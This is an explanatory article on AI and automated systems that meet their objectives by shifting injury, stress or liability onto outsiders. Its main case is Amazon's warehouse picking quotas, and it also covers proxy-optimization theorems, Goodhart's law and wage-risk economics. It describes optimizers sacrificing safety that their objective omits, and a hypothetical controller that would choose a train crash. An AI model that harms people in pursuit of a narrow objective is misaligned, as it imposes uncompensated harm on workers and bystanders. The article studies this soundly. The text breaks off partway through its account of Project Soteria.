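# AI systems that meet their objectives by shifting risk onto people outside the objective

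## What it means for a system to succeed by moving risk to others

An automated system displaces risk when it meets its target by making injury, distress or legal blame more likely for people whose harm the target leaves out. For example, Claims Journal (2024) reported that Amazon's own researchers studied warehouse workers who take items from robotic storage units and found that back injuries became more likely as workers picked more items in a shift. A shift can therefore meet its picking target while the workers' risk of back injury rises.

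AI alignment and risk regulation are both relevant to this subject. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Risk regulation is the older field, and the economists and lawyers who study it have long dealt with measures that reduce one danger and create another.

### Terms

An objective is the quantity a system is built or told to maximize. In the warehouse it is the number of items a worker picks per hour. The operator is the organization that sets the objective and runs the system, here Amazon.

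Items per hour is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in that captures only part of what people want. Customers want their parcels soon and presumably do not want anyone hurt on the way, but speed is much easier to measure than safety. LaCroix (2026) notes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a model cannot tell the proxy from the task behind it.

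An outsider is a person whose harm the objective does not count, even if that person is an employee. A warehouse picker is an outsider to an items-per-hour objective, because a bad back lowers the figure only once the pain slows the work.

A side effect is a change that a system causes while pursuing an objective that does not account for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and it will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in the way. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and nobody can list everything in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may do major damage for a tiny gain on the task. Later mathematical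 work makes this argument precise.

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on someone who is not party to it and that the decider does not bear. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a stand-in for externalities, which they see as the real concern, because no one needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

Harm to people outside the objective is not always an externality. A warehouse picker agrees to do the job for a wage, and the employer may pay for treatment. If the picker knew the danger and the money covers the harm, the operator has paid for it, even though the picking target still ignores back injuries. A pedestrian knocked down by a hurried courier, however, did not agree to the risk. Wiener (1998) makes a similar point in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, an article on harm caused by protective measures. Crews who clean up toxic sites may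 accept the danger more freely than nearby residents do, and so may be better compensated in advance.

### A three-part test

A system has displaced risk if all of the following are true:

1. The system met its objective.
2. At least one outsider's expected harm rose, compared with a stated alternative.
3. The rise helped to meet the objective.

Expected harm is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up, so a system can displace risk even during a work shift when nobody gets hurt. For the system to succeed this way, the operator must benefit from workers' exposure to injury, but need not benefit from an injury itself and usually doesn't, because an injured picker works slowly.

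Let J be the score on the objective, T the target and H an outsider's expected harm. Let a be the way the system actually works and b the stated alternative. Risk displacement requires that J(a) ≥ T, that H(a) > H(b), and that, with the same budget, the best achievable score is below J(a) if H must not exceed H(b). The budget is held fixed because an operator can often maintain the speed and protect workers' backs by buying better workstations. In that case, the operator's gain from the extra risk is the money saved by not buying them.

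Most disputes will be about which alternative to compare the system with. Amodei and colleagues faced this problem with their robot. Penalizing every difference between the room now and the room at the start would make the robot resist changes that other people make. Comparing the robot with one that does nothing is better, but stopping suddenly while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive. They also suggest comparing the robot with a way of working that is known to be safe, even if it isn't the best at the task. For cleanup crews, Wiener counts only the danger beyond what they would have faced in other jobs. For a picker, the alternative could be the same job at a slower pace or a job somewhere else. The slower pace is more useful here because it isolates the risk that the target adds.

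Picking passes the test, at least on the account in the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labor committee. According to the staff, Amazon's researchers identified an upper limit on the picking rate that would prevent back injuries, workers regularly exceeded it, and the company declined to impose it. Take a shift that reaches its target at a pace above the limit:

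- The objective is met.
- Compared with the same shift at the limit, the expected harm to backs is higher.
- The extra picks that raise the score are the same movements that strain the back.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that federal safety inspectors had separately found that some Amazon workers were at high risk of lower back injury from twisting, bending and making long reaches up to nine times a minute. Amazon called the researchers' proposed solutions, which included more breaks, ineffective and said it had pursued other ergonomic improvements. If breaks do not help, a shift with more breaks is a poor alternative to compare against, but this does not affect the comparison with slower picking.

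An ordinary accident does not meet the test. Suppose a shelf bracket with a hidden casting flaw gives way and hurts a picker on a day when the warehouse meets its target. The bracket would have failed at any pace, so the expected harm is no higher than on a slow day, and the flaw did not help the warehouse meet its target. The same injury would meet the test if the operator had cancelled shelf inspections to keep the aisles open and an inspection would have found the flaw, because the cancellation would have helped the warehouse meet its target by putting pickers at greater risk.

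A system can displace risk onto others whether or not anyone intends it to. Amodei and colleagues reserve the word "accident" for unintended harm from a badly designed system. Risk displacement can be an accident in that sense, but it can also continue for years after the operator learns of it.

### Putting a number on injury

For injuries at work in the United States, the usual measure is the recordable injury rate. A recordable injury is one that needs more than first aid. The formula, as set out in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm’s Incidence Rate for Safety Management*, is:

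injury rate = (number of cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked by all employees

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 employees work at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers a year. The Bureau's version counts illnesses as well as injuries. In its fictitious example, a machinery maker with 7 cases in 400,000 hours worked has a rate of 3.5.

How good the example firm's rate of 3.5 looks depends on which benchmark the firm picks. The rate is 22% below the average for the whole industry, which is 4.5. Among firms of similar size, it is 46% below the average of 6.5 but only 29% below the median of 4.9, because some of those firms have very high rates that raise the average. The Senate staff accuse Amazon of choosing misleading comparisons, and Michigan Public reported that Amazon stood by its method.

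The injury rate is also a proxy. It excludes injuries treated only with first aid, such as a strained back that gets an ice pack. It also excludes injuries to bystanders, because it counts only employees' injuries and hours. A low rate shows that employees had few recorded injuries, but not that the operation is safe for everyone it affects.

### What moves, and who receives it

A system can shift stress and liability onto others as well as injury. Stress can move to the people who review disturbing images so that a platform's users do not have to see them. Liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, can move without anyone being hurt more than before. The people who bear these risks may be workers, bystanders or downstream users, who rely on the system's output and find out later what it left undone.

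It also matters whether the risk changes in kind as it moves. Graham and Wiener (1995) drew this distinction for health and environmental rules in *Risk vs. Risk*. They start from the "target risk" that a measure is meant to reduce and look for a "countervailing risk" that the measure creates. Esty sets out their four outcomes in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the book, and Sovacool (2024) gives an example of each in *The low‐carbon risk society*.

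| Outcome | What happens to the risk | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Stays the same kind | The same people | A ban on cancer-causing fungicides lets fungi spread other cancer-causing compounds in food |
| Substitution | Becomes a different kind | The same people | The ban raises food prices, and consumers turn to cheap salty food and risk heart disease |
| Transfer | Stays the same kind | Other people | A factory cleans up its air emissions by sending hazardous waste to a landfill with neighbors of its own |
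| Transformation | Becomes a different kind | Other people | The factory closes, the neighbors breathe cleaner air and the workers lose their jobs |

Risk displacement is always a transfer or a transformation, because the harm has to land on an outsider. Airbags come close to a pure transfer. By 1997, according to figures that Wiener cites, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Police chases are a transformation, since the danger that a suspect will commit another crime becomes the danger of a crash. Of 8,074 chases in California in 1994, 1,983 ended in collisions, which injured 409 innocent bystanders and killed 12. (Wiener offers such examples to show how common the problem is and does not vouch for each one.)

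The scheme needs some adjustment to fit an automated system, because most operators are pursuing output, not trying to reduce a danger to the public. They reduce their own risks, such as late orders, lost customers or lawsuits. Fast picking is then a transformation, because it turns the operator's risk of a late parcel into the picker's risk of a bad back. A contract that makes a driver liable for a software error is a transfer, because the risk is still a lawsuit but the driver now bears it. Transfers are easier to judge because the harm is in the same units before and after. To judge a transformation, someone has to decide how many minutes of delivery time are worth one injured back, and an operator whose objective includes only delivery time never has to make that decision openly.

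Graham and Wiener also explain why deciders miss these effects. The people affected are often outside the decider's remit and have no say, a problem that Esty reports they call "omitted voice". Risk that falls on these people is an externality. Looking back after 25 years, Wiener's *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020) adds narrow missions and fragmented institutions as causes, and holds that the problem is narrowness and has little to do with the choice between government and markets. A Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York, described in Wiener's earlier article, found higher rates of treatment-caused injury among uninsured patients and in hospitals in poor minority neighborhoods, after controlling for other factors. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if harm falls mostly on people whose complaints carry the least weight.

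### Direct and social alignment

Whether shifting risk onto others counts as misalignment depends on whose goals are the standard. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on third parties. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

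Two of their examples show that the type of alignment failure depends on what the operator wants. In both, Mark builds the same recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarization by the same amount. In the first, Mark learns of this and does not change course. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system did what its operator wanted but harmed the public. In the second, Mark is dismayed by the polarization. Direct alignment has then failed as well, because the goal he wrote down was narrower than the one he had.

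A socially aligned system can still impose some externalities. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a system that displaces some jobs but creates a great deal of value, and society may well want to keep such a system. Social alignment also does not require people to agree on everything. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method short of dictatorship can, in general, turn individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking. Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking, in which people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. A system violates social alignment when its choices contradict the rankings that people generally agree on.

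Nearly everyone would prefer the same delivery speed with fewer injuries, so a warehouse operator that turns down a cheap fix is going against a broad consensus. People disagree about how much slower deliveries should become to prevent one more back injury. The three-part test identifies when risk has been displaced, but it does not by itself show that displacing it was wrong.

### "The operator got what it wanted"

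Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, defined an aligned system as one that tries to do what its operator wants. Some will argue that the system here is aligned in this sense, because its operator asked for speed and it delivered speed. Korinek and Balwit point out that an operator may want something that does great harm to others.

The objection is correct about direct alignment. But a system is always aligned with someone, and LaCroix argues that it can be well aligned relative to one party and misaligned relative to another. On this view, the most important cases are those in which the people who build, run or profit from a system are not the people it affects. Calling the picking system aligned without specifying with whom means adopting the operator's standard without saying so.

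The objection also assumes that the operator wanted only speed. An operator that wants healthy workers but builds only speed into the objective is in the position of the dismayed Mark. Such an operator needs a better objective and will probably welcome one. An indifferent operator instead needs a reason to change, such as a prohibition, a tax on the harm or a right for injured people to sue.

### "The fault is management's"

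The other common objection is that bad management is to blame, not the software, because managers chose the picking rate and turned down the limit.

Much of that is true, and the test does not excuse managers. Korinek and Balwit describe the traditional arrangement as "social alignment by extension", in which society holds operators to its norms and operators make sure their systems comply. They say this works only if the operator follows the norms itself and the system does exactly what the operator intends. Where either condition fails, they argue, it is worth having rules that apply directly to the system. Such rules can also make a bad operator easier to catch. For example, bias in lending is easier to establish in an algorithm than it was when individual loan officers made decisions one at a time.

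Blaming managers can also leave the cause in place. The Harvard hospital study attributed 72.3% of treatment-caused injuries to something other than physician error. Wiener attributes most of the problem to how institutions divide work and information. If a warehouse replaces a harsh manager with a kind one but keeps the same objective, the kind one may come under the same pressure.

The objection is strongest when the software decides little, as in picking, where people set the rate and do the lifting. It weakens when a system chooses routes, deadlines or its own sequence of actions, because the system can then raise its score in ways that no manager proposed or reviewed.

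## Why optimization pushes costs onto whatever the objective omits

A system that chooses its own routes, deadlines or sequence of actions can shift risk onto other people just by searching for a higher score. Keeping people safe usually takes time, money or attention. If the objective gives no credit for safety, the system will score higher by using those resources for something else.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) puts this reasoning into a mathematical model. In the model, a person asks a robot to improve the world but describes only part of what the person wants. The paper examines what happens to the parts left out.

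### The model

The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. Each attribute is something the person cares about, such as parcels delivered or healthy backs, and a higher number is better. The model also has these parts:

- The person's utility, U, measures how good a state is for the person. It rises when any attribute rises.
- The proxy is the objective that the person gives the robot. It mentions only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. It rises with each attribute it mentions and does not respond to the others.
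- The resource constraint limits which states are possible. Each state s has a cost C(s), which rises with every attribute, and a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0.
- Each attribute has a lower bound, the lowest value it can take.

The robot changes the world gradually and, in the long run, raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows. These are the model's only assumptions about how the robot works, so the results apply to a crude search as well as a clever one.

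Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content platform that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

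If no attribute can go below zero, the best possible ranking of content gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20, while the ranking with the highest proxy score gives revenue and engagement about 7.1 each and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever pair of attributes the designers chose for the proxy.

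### Why the omitted attribute falls to its lower bound

Theorem 1 of the paper covers the case in which the robot's changes settle down to a final state. In that state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the final state leaves some unmentioned attribute above its lower bound.
2. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it does not mention the attribute, and the cost C falls.
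3. Use the resources this frees to raise a mentioned attribute slightly. The new state is possible, and its proxy score is higher.
4. The robot could therefore still improve its score, so the supposed final state was not final.

The proof does not depend on the size of the loss. The robot will make the swap for any gain in the proxy, however small, even if the person greatly values what the robot gives up.

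Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that it may not even be bad, because the lower bound might be tolerable or the gains elsewhere might outweigh the loss.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the outcome is certain to be bad. Name any level of utility, however low. Optimizing the proxy for long enough will bring utility down to that level or below it, if both of these conditions hold:

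- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the level named. Formally, for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its edges.
- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough lower bound, so that things become very bad before the attribute stops falling.

The compactness condition is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every proxy. Without it, the robot can push some proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

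The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra utility from a small increase, divided by the extra cost of that increase. As the robot puts more resources into parcels, each additional parcel adds less utility for the resources it uses. The safety it gives up in exchange remains at least as valuable, so at some point each swap does more harm than good.

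The early swaps can still be worthwhile. Small improvements in the proxy also raise utility if the proxy includes the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity and the robot wastes nothing. Problems arise when the robot keeps optimizing the same proxy after the balance of sensitivities has changed. In principle, the person can keep updating the proxy. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this requires someone to measure every attribute, and people mostly use proxies because they can't do that.

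Neth also argues that Theorem 2 explains less than it seems to, because the lower bound may stop the decline early. In one of his examples, value is x + y, neither can go below zero, and a state is possible only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only x. Optimization ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, whatever the starting point:

- Starting from x = 2 and y = 2, total value rises from 4 to about 4.25.
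- Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, it falls from 6 to about 4.25.

The best possible total was about 6.64. The proxy falls short of that in both cases, but it leaves things worse than before in only one.

He also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a floor, meaning a limit on how bad things can get. Optimizing a proxy can do harm even if such a limit exists.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the proxy will eventually leave things worse than they were at the start. The condition seems reasonable for warehouses, because most pickers' backs are not ruined today and few people would prefer a warehouse where every picker's back was ruined, however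 many parcels it shipped.

Both versions of the argument are about the long run. Neither shows how soon the damage will come, and an operator may stop the optimization long before it does.

### An outsider's safety as the omitted attribute

Treating an outsider's safety as the omitted attribute applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model beyond what they prove. Their model has a single principal, the person whose utility counts, and every attribute is something this person values. They leave combining several people's preferences to future work.

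The principal in the model can stand for society. Utility then includes the safety of everyone affected, and both theorems become results about social alignment. This assumes there is a correct way to weigh one person's injury against another person's parcel.

The other way is to keep the operator as the principal and suppose that the operator does not care about the outsider. Theorem 2 then gives the operator no reason for concern, because the outsider's loss does not affect the operator's utility. Theorem 1 still applies because, as Neth points out, its proof assumes that the proxy increases with the attributes it mentions but makes no such assumption about true utility. If the search settles on a final state, the outsider's safety ends at its lower bound whether or not the operator cares about that safety.

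Neth suggests thinking of the attributes as people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. Optimizing the proxy produces the best deal for the people present, and the attributes it omits are the people who are absent. A fair settlement would leave the absent people something, but the proxy doesn't reward a system for doing so.

The model's lower bound and resource constraint need care when applied to real people. In a warehouse, the lower bound is wherever something stops the decline, such as workers quitting or a legal limit on the pace. Because of the resource constraint, the theorem applies only to safety that uses up something the system could otherwise use to raise its score. A courier can save minutes by endangering pedestrians on the route but would save none by endangering people in another city, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the latter.

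### A worked example: setting the pace

In an invented example, a warehouse firm can ask its workers for x items an hour above a comfortable pace. The extra items bring in 10x. Working faster costs the firm 0.05x² in mistakes and wear on equipment, and it causes injuries that cost another 0.05x². The firm bears a share s of the injury cost, and its workers bear the rest.

firm's gain = 10x − 0.05x² − s × 0.05x²

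Each extra item brings in 10. At pace x, it also adds 0.1x to the firm's own costs and 0.1x to the cost of injuries, of which the firm pays a share s. The firm raises the pace until the extra revenue equals its extra cost, 10 = 0.1x(1 + s), so it chooses x = 100/(1 + s).

| Firm's share of injury cost (s) | Extra items an hour (x) | Firm's gain | Injury cost left with workers | Total gain, firm and workers |
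|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

When the firm pays for every injury, it chooses the pace that is best for the firm and workers together. If it pays for none (s = 0), its own gain doubles, but the total gain falls to zero. Part of the firm's increase is money it no longer spends on injuries. Even then, speeding up from 50 to 100 earns the firm only 125 more, while the workers lose 375 more.

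The middle row is probably the most realistic. At 80 extra items, the last item is worth nothing to the firm and costs its workers 6. Dorman and Boden, in *Risk without reward*, a 2021 report for the Economic Policy Institute, give reasons to think that American employers pay well under the full cost. Injuries that keep people off work for a week or more reduce their earnings by around 20% on average over at least the next ten years. Only half to three-quarters of injured workers eligible for cash benefits from workers' compensation, the insurance scheme for injuries at work, receive them. These figures suggest that s is below 1, though they aren't enough to calculate it.

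The outcome in the example is milder than in Theorem 1. The firm stops at 100 even when it pays for no injuries, because beyond that point its own costs rise faster than its income. Giving up more safety would no longer raise its score, so it can't make the swap used in the proof. Real operators also have costs that limit how fast they can go, so we should expect many to displace some risk without pushing safety to the lowest possible level.

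The example also shows why firms may not measure the harm. Neth defines the loss from a proxy as the best achievable value minus the value the proxy leads to. With s at zero, that loss is 250, so the firm and workers together would benefit from any measurement that cost less than 250 and led to the best pace. But the firm would lose 125 by slowing to 50, even if it still paid for no injuries, so it has no reason to commission the measurement.

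### Counting the harm at too low a price

The theorems do not cover the obvious fix, which is to add injuries to the objective. Neth calls the proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study "subset proxies", because they omit attributes, and lists the restriction to such proxies as a limitation of the model. A proxy could instead include every attribute but combine them too simply, for instance by giving equal weight to two that deserve different weights. It could also measure something that people don't value but that usually accompanies what they do value. Neth still thinks subset proxies are worth studying, because so much of what matters is hard to measure.

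*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute people care about but may exchange one for another at the wrong rate. On the Pareto frontier, no attribute can rise unless another falls. The paper shows that if the attributes can only vary within limits, every state on this frontier is the best state according to some tradeoff proxy. A system that optimizes a tradeoff proxy could therefore end up in a very bad state on the frontier, even though the proxy gives credit for everything people want.

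One example is a system that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. Some objectives of this kind are still highest when the kitchen serves as many meals as it can and gives up customer satisfaction completely.

The same thing happens in the middle row of the pace example, where the firm's objective includes injuries but prices them at a quarter of their cost, and the total gain falls from 250 to 160. Adding injuries to a warehouse's objective helps only to the extent that the price put on them is high enough.

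Cross and colleagues show that bad tradeoff proxies exist, but not that they are likely. The worst imaginable outcome is possible only if some state is neither better on every count nor worse on every count than any other state, which they consider unnatural. Unlike a proxy that omits safety altogether, a tradeoff proxy leads to the frontier, so the system will not sacrifice safety for nothing.

The same paper considers objectives that agree with people about almost every state. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, which allow four settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. A controller could agree with them about the first three but rate the crash 1, in which case it would choose the crash. Its designers might never notice the error if they tested it only on the other three settings. This again proves only that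 such an objective can exist, but it is a good reason to test objectives on rare and dangerous cases as well as ordinary ones.

### When stronger optimization is harmless

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always turn out badly. *Goodhart's law* is the name for the general problem, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results on when selecting harder for a high proxy score starts to hurt. The answer depends on the gap between the proxy and the true goal, and in particular on how common extreme values are in each:

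- If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme gaps, choosing the top scorers still finds good options.
- As extreme gaps become more common, selecting harder eventually stops helping.
- If they are more common still, selecting harder makes the expected result worse.

For a warehouse, this means asking why the fastest shifts are fast. Copying them may be safe if the teams are skilled and well equipped, but it will spread the danger if they are fast because people skipped the safe way to lift. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the result can also depend on how the gap and the goal are related. It calls for studies of how often extreme gaps occur in real applications, so an operator can't tell from the theory alone which case applies.

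Safety and output can also rise together. A clear aisle is both faster to walk along and harder to trip in. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what such links mean for pay. Their employer wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one of them. Suppose the measurement is exact and the worker does some of each task. The best bonus for a unit of measured work is then:

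bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more of the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one task makes the other harder and negative if it makes the other easier. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. If B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and C₂₂ = 1, the bonus should be 10 when the tasks do not affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), 6 when they compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) and 14 when they help each other (C₁₂ = −0.5).

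An employer should therefore push hard for output where speed and safety go together, and gently where they compete. Sometimes the best bonus is none at all. In one of their cases, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. The best contract pays a fixed sum with nothing extra for speed. (This relies on their assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.)

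Their theory explains that sensible employers often avoid strong incentives because they suffer when the unmeasured task goes badly. A homeowner who offers a bonus for speed, for example, regrets it when the cupboards are crooked. Employers have less reason to avoid strong incentives when the harm falls on outsiders. An operator whose pickers develop bad backs regrets only the share s of the cost that it pays.

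Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and the remaining tasks into another. A warehouse could protect its machines this way by giving their maintenance to a separate crew. It cannot protect pickers this way, because whoever does the lifting also bears the risk of back injury.

Safety and output sometimes rise together, which is an exception to the argument, but this may not last. Once an operator has made the improvements that serve both, such as clearing the aisles, it can raise output further only by giving something up.

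### Does higher pay already cover the risk?

Many economists would reply that the operator already pays for the risk through higher wages, because workers will not take a dangerous job unless it pays more than a safe one. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, and *The Value of Saving a Life* was an early attempt to test it, using death rates in risky occupations. As *On the Measurement of Job Risk in Hedonic Wage Models* (2014) explains, the differential gives employers a reason to make work safer, because a safer job costs less to fill.

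In the pace example, this objection implies that s is really 1. If insurance covers a quarter of the injury cost and workers demand higher wages for the rest, the firm pays the full cost and chooses the best pace, 50. The objection is serious, but it depends on several conditions.

Workers need to know, before they accept a job, how risky it is at the pace they will actually work. According to the Senate staff, the safe limit on picking came from Amazon's own researchers. An applicant who had not seen that research could hardly have asked for a wage that reflected the risk.

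**Workers need to be free to leave.** Conversable Economist's *Do riskier jobs get correspondingly higher pay* (2021) notes that pay may not follow risk closely if workers don't act as if they have comparable jobs to go to. In *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials for Injury Risk*, Bender and Mridha show that, in theory, the extra pay for injury risk is lower when workers risk unemployment. Using American survey data and local unemployment rates, they found that unemployment can have quite a large effect on estimates of this premium.

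**The extra pay has to rise with the pace.** Suppose that s is 0.25 and workers expect a pace of 80. They demand a flat premium of 240 to cover their share of the injuries. Because the premium stays the same whatever the pace, the firm gains nothing by slowing down. It still chooses 80 and ends up with 160. If it could credibly promise to keep to 50, it would end up with 250.

An optimizer takes a cost into account only if its objective includes that cost. A firm may pay workers a premium for risky work, but if the software that sets their pace counts only items per hour, it ignores that premium.

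Researchers disagree about whether the premium exists. Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, analyzed American household data from 1982. Their estimates changed dramatically when they included industry characteristics and used other measures of risk. Their strongest finding was that nonunion workers probably had the opposite of a premium, with relatively high risk and low wages. Dorman and Boden reject the claim that wages fully compensate workers and that safety regulation is therefore largely unnecessary.

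Other economists think the studies that find little or no premium are flawed. Sullivan and To (2013) argue in *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage Differentials* that jobs differ in their overall value to workers, which biases the usual estimates. People also do not end up in jobs at random, which makes the premium look smaller than it is. Using data on all jobs in Brazil from 2003 to 2010, Lavetti and Schmutte (2018) found in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility* that common methods of following workers over time made this error worse.

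Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, calls the theory a cornerstone of labor economics but acknowledges that its estimates have had persistent credibility problems. The argument continues. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post, objects to a news story's example of lumberjacks who earn an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them. The blogger, persuaded by Dorman's work, believes the example is made up.

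Some workers probably do receive extra pay for danger, especially if they are well informed and can easily find other work. But the reply holds only if that extra pay covers all of the remaining harm and rises as the pace rises, and the evidence does not establish either.

Pedestrians have no contract with the delivery platform and no wage that could rise to compensate them when couriers ride faster. Most do not know how much risk a given platform adds to their street, and they cannot avoid it by changing jobs. Unless the law makes the operator or the courier's insurer pay, injured pedestrians bear the cost. Even when the law does, the payment will slow couriers down only if its cost falls on whoever sets the deadlines.

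## How work quotas turn speed into injuries

In the pace example, the firm picked a speed and its workers kept to it. A real warehouse needs a system of measurement and discipline to keep thousands of workers at that speed, because they tire at different times. The most detailed public account of such a system is the 2024 report on Amazon by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee.

The Senate HELP Committee report comes from one party's staff, and it recommends seven bills. The committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, opened the inquiry with a letter that already called Amazon's warehouses "uniquely dangerous" (reprinted in *Appendix C*). The staff interviewed 135 current and former workers who answered a request for information, and people with complaints are more likely to answer. Amazon supplied 285 documents, but only eight were internal documents about speed and injuries. Those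 eight are stronger evidence than the interviews because Amazon employees wrote them for Amazon's managers, although critics of the company chose which passages to highlight.

### How Amazon sets and enforces the pace

The rate is the number of tasks an hour that Amazon expects a worker to complete. "Pace" here means the number the worker actually completes. As the Senate staff describe it, the system works like this:

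1. Each job at each site has a rate. Workers in robotic warehouses reported rates of up to 350 items an hour for putting items away and up to 450 for picking. For a machine that heat-seals small packages, the rate was 600, or one package every six seconds.
2. Robots carry tall shelving units to the worker. The next unit often arrives as soon as the last one leaves, so the worker has no natural pause.
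3. Software measures the time between one scan and the next, which Amazon calls "takt time". A timer on the workstation screen restarts at every scan.
4. Software also adds up the time when a worker is inactive or logged out without a valid reason. Once this reaches half an hour in a shift, it counts as "unknown idle time". Above an hour, it counts as "time off task".
5. Each week, Amazon compares the workers who do the same job at the same site. The slowest 5% may receive an automatic write-up, and repeated write-ups lead to dismissal.
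6. At several sites or more, junior managers have to speak to the slowest workers during the shift. Software lists the conversations they still have to hold, and they must explain missed targets to their own superiors.

The measurements leave little room for interruptions. One worker had to average 13 seconds between scans over a whole shift, including time for restroom trips and machine faults. At that rate, a worker who steps away for ten minutes misses about 46 scans and would have to average about 11 seconds over the next hour to make them up. Another worker attributed 48 minutes of idle time to several restroom trips in a warehouse of a million square feet. The manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning for the other 34.

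Amazon has repeatedly denied that it has quotas. In its public reply to the Senate staff, Amazon says its expectations reflect what the team at each site is achieving that week, adjusted for things like the season. It says it asks people only for what the vast majority are already doing, and it told the Senate staff that it dismisses very few people for slowness.

This kind of standard can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. If workers speed up to stay out of the slowest 5%, the team's results improve, and the expectation rises with them. Someone is always in the slowest 5%, however fast the team works. In 2020, Amazon wrote up only those in this group who were also working at half the rate or less. This safeguard would spare most people in a fast team, but the Senate staff do not know whether it still applies. Amazon lowered the share from 5% to 3% in October 2020 and later put it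 back to 5%.

### How a faster pace causes injuries

In 2023, 57% of recordable injuries at Amazon were musculoskeletal disorders, which are strains, sprains and other damage to muscles, tendons, joints and spinal discs. In its ergonomics policy, Amazon rates these disorders "very likely" when a worker repeats a movement often and for much of a shift.

The required pace also discourages workers from following safety rules. Amazon tells workers to use a step stool for high shelves and to lift heavy items in pairs. The software counts the time spent fetching a stool or waiting for a colleague against the worker, and gives no credit for the safer lift. "People are scared to take time to grab step stools," one worker told the Senate staff. Workers who skip these steps trade safety for speed. This is the swap in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, except that the worker makes it and also bears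 the risk.

Some injuries have more to do with the layout of the job than with its pace. Amazon did not consult its ergonomics engineers when it created a position in which workers move packages from a cart to a conveyor belt. That position led to 255 recordable musculoskeletal disorders in nine months. The cart's shelves made workers bend low and reach high, which strains the back and shoulders even at a moderate pace. In 2022, Amazon redesigned the workstations for another position and expected to reduce the risk factors for back injury by up to 53%, though better equipment does not remove the effect of repetition.

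### Project Soteria

In early 2020, injury rates in Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up Project Soteria to find out why.

The pandemic had led Amazon to change several policies at about the same time. It stopped monitoring rates in early March, paused speed write-ups two weeks later and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. The Soteria team analyzed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. It looked at 42 variables, including customer demand, the weight people lifted, staffing, write-ups and earlier injuries. According to the documents that the Senate staff obtained, the team found that:

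- Injuries were most strongly correlated with the number of orders at a site, the number of items each worker handled an hour and the total weight each worker lifted.
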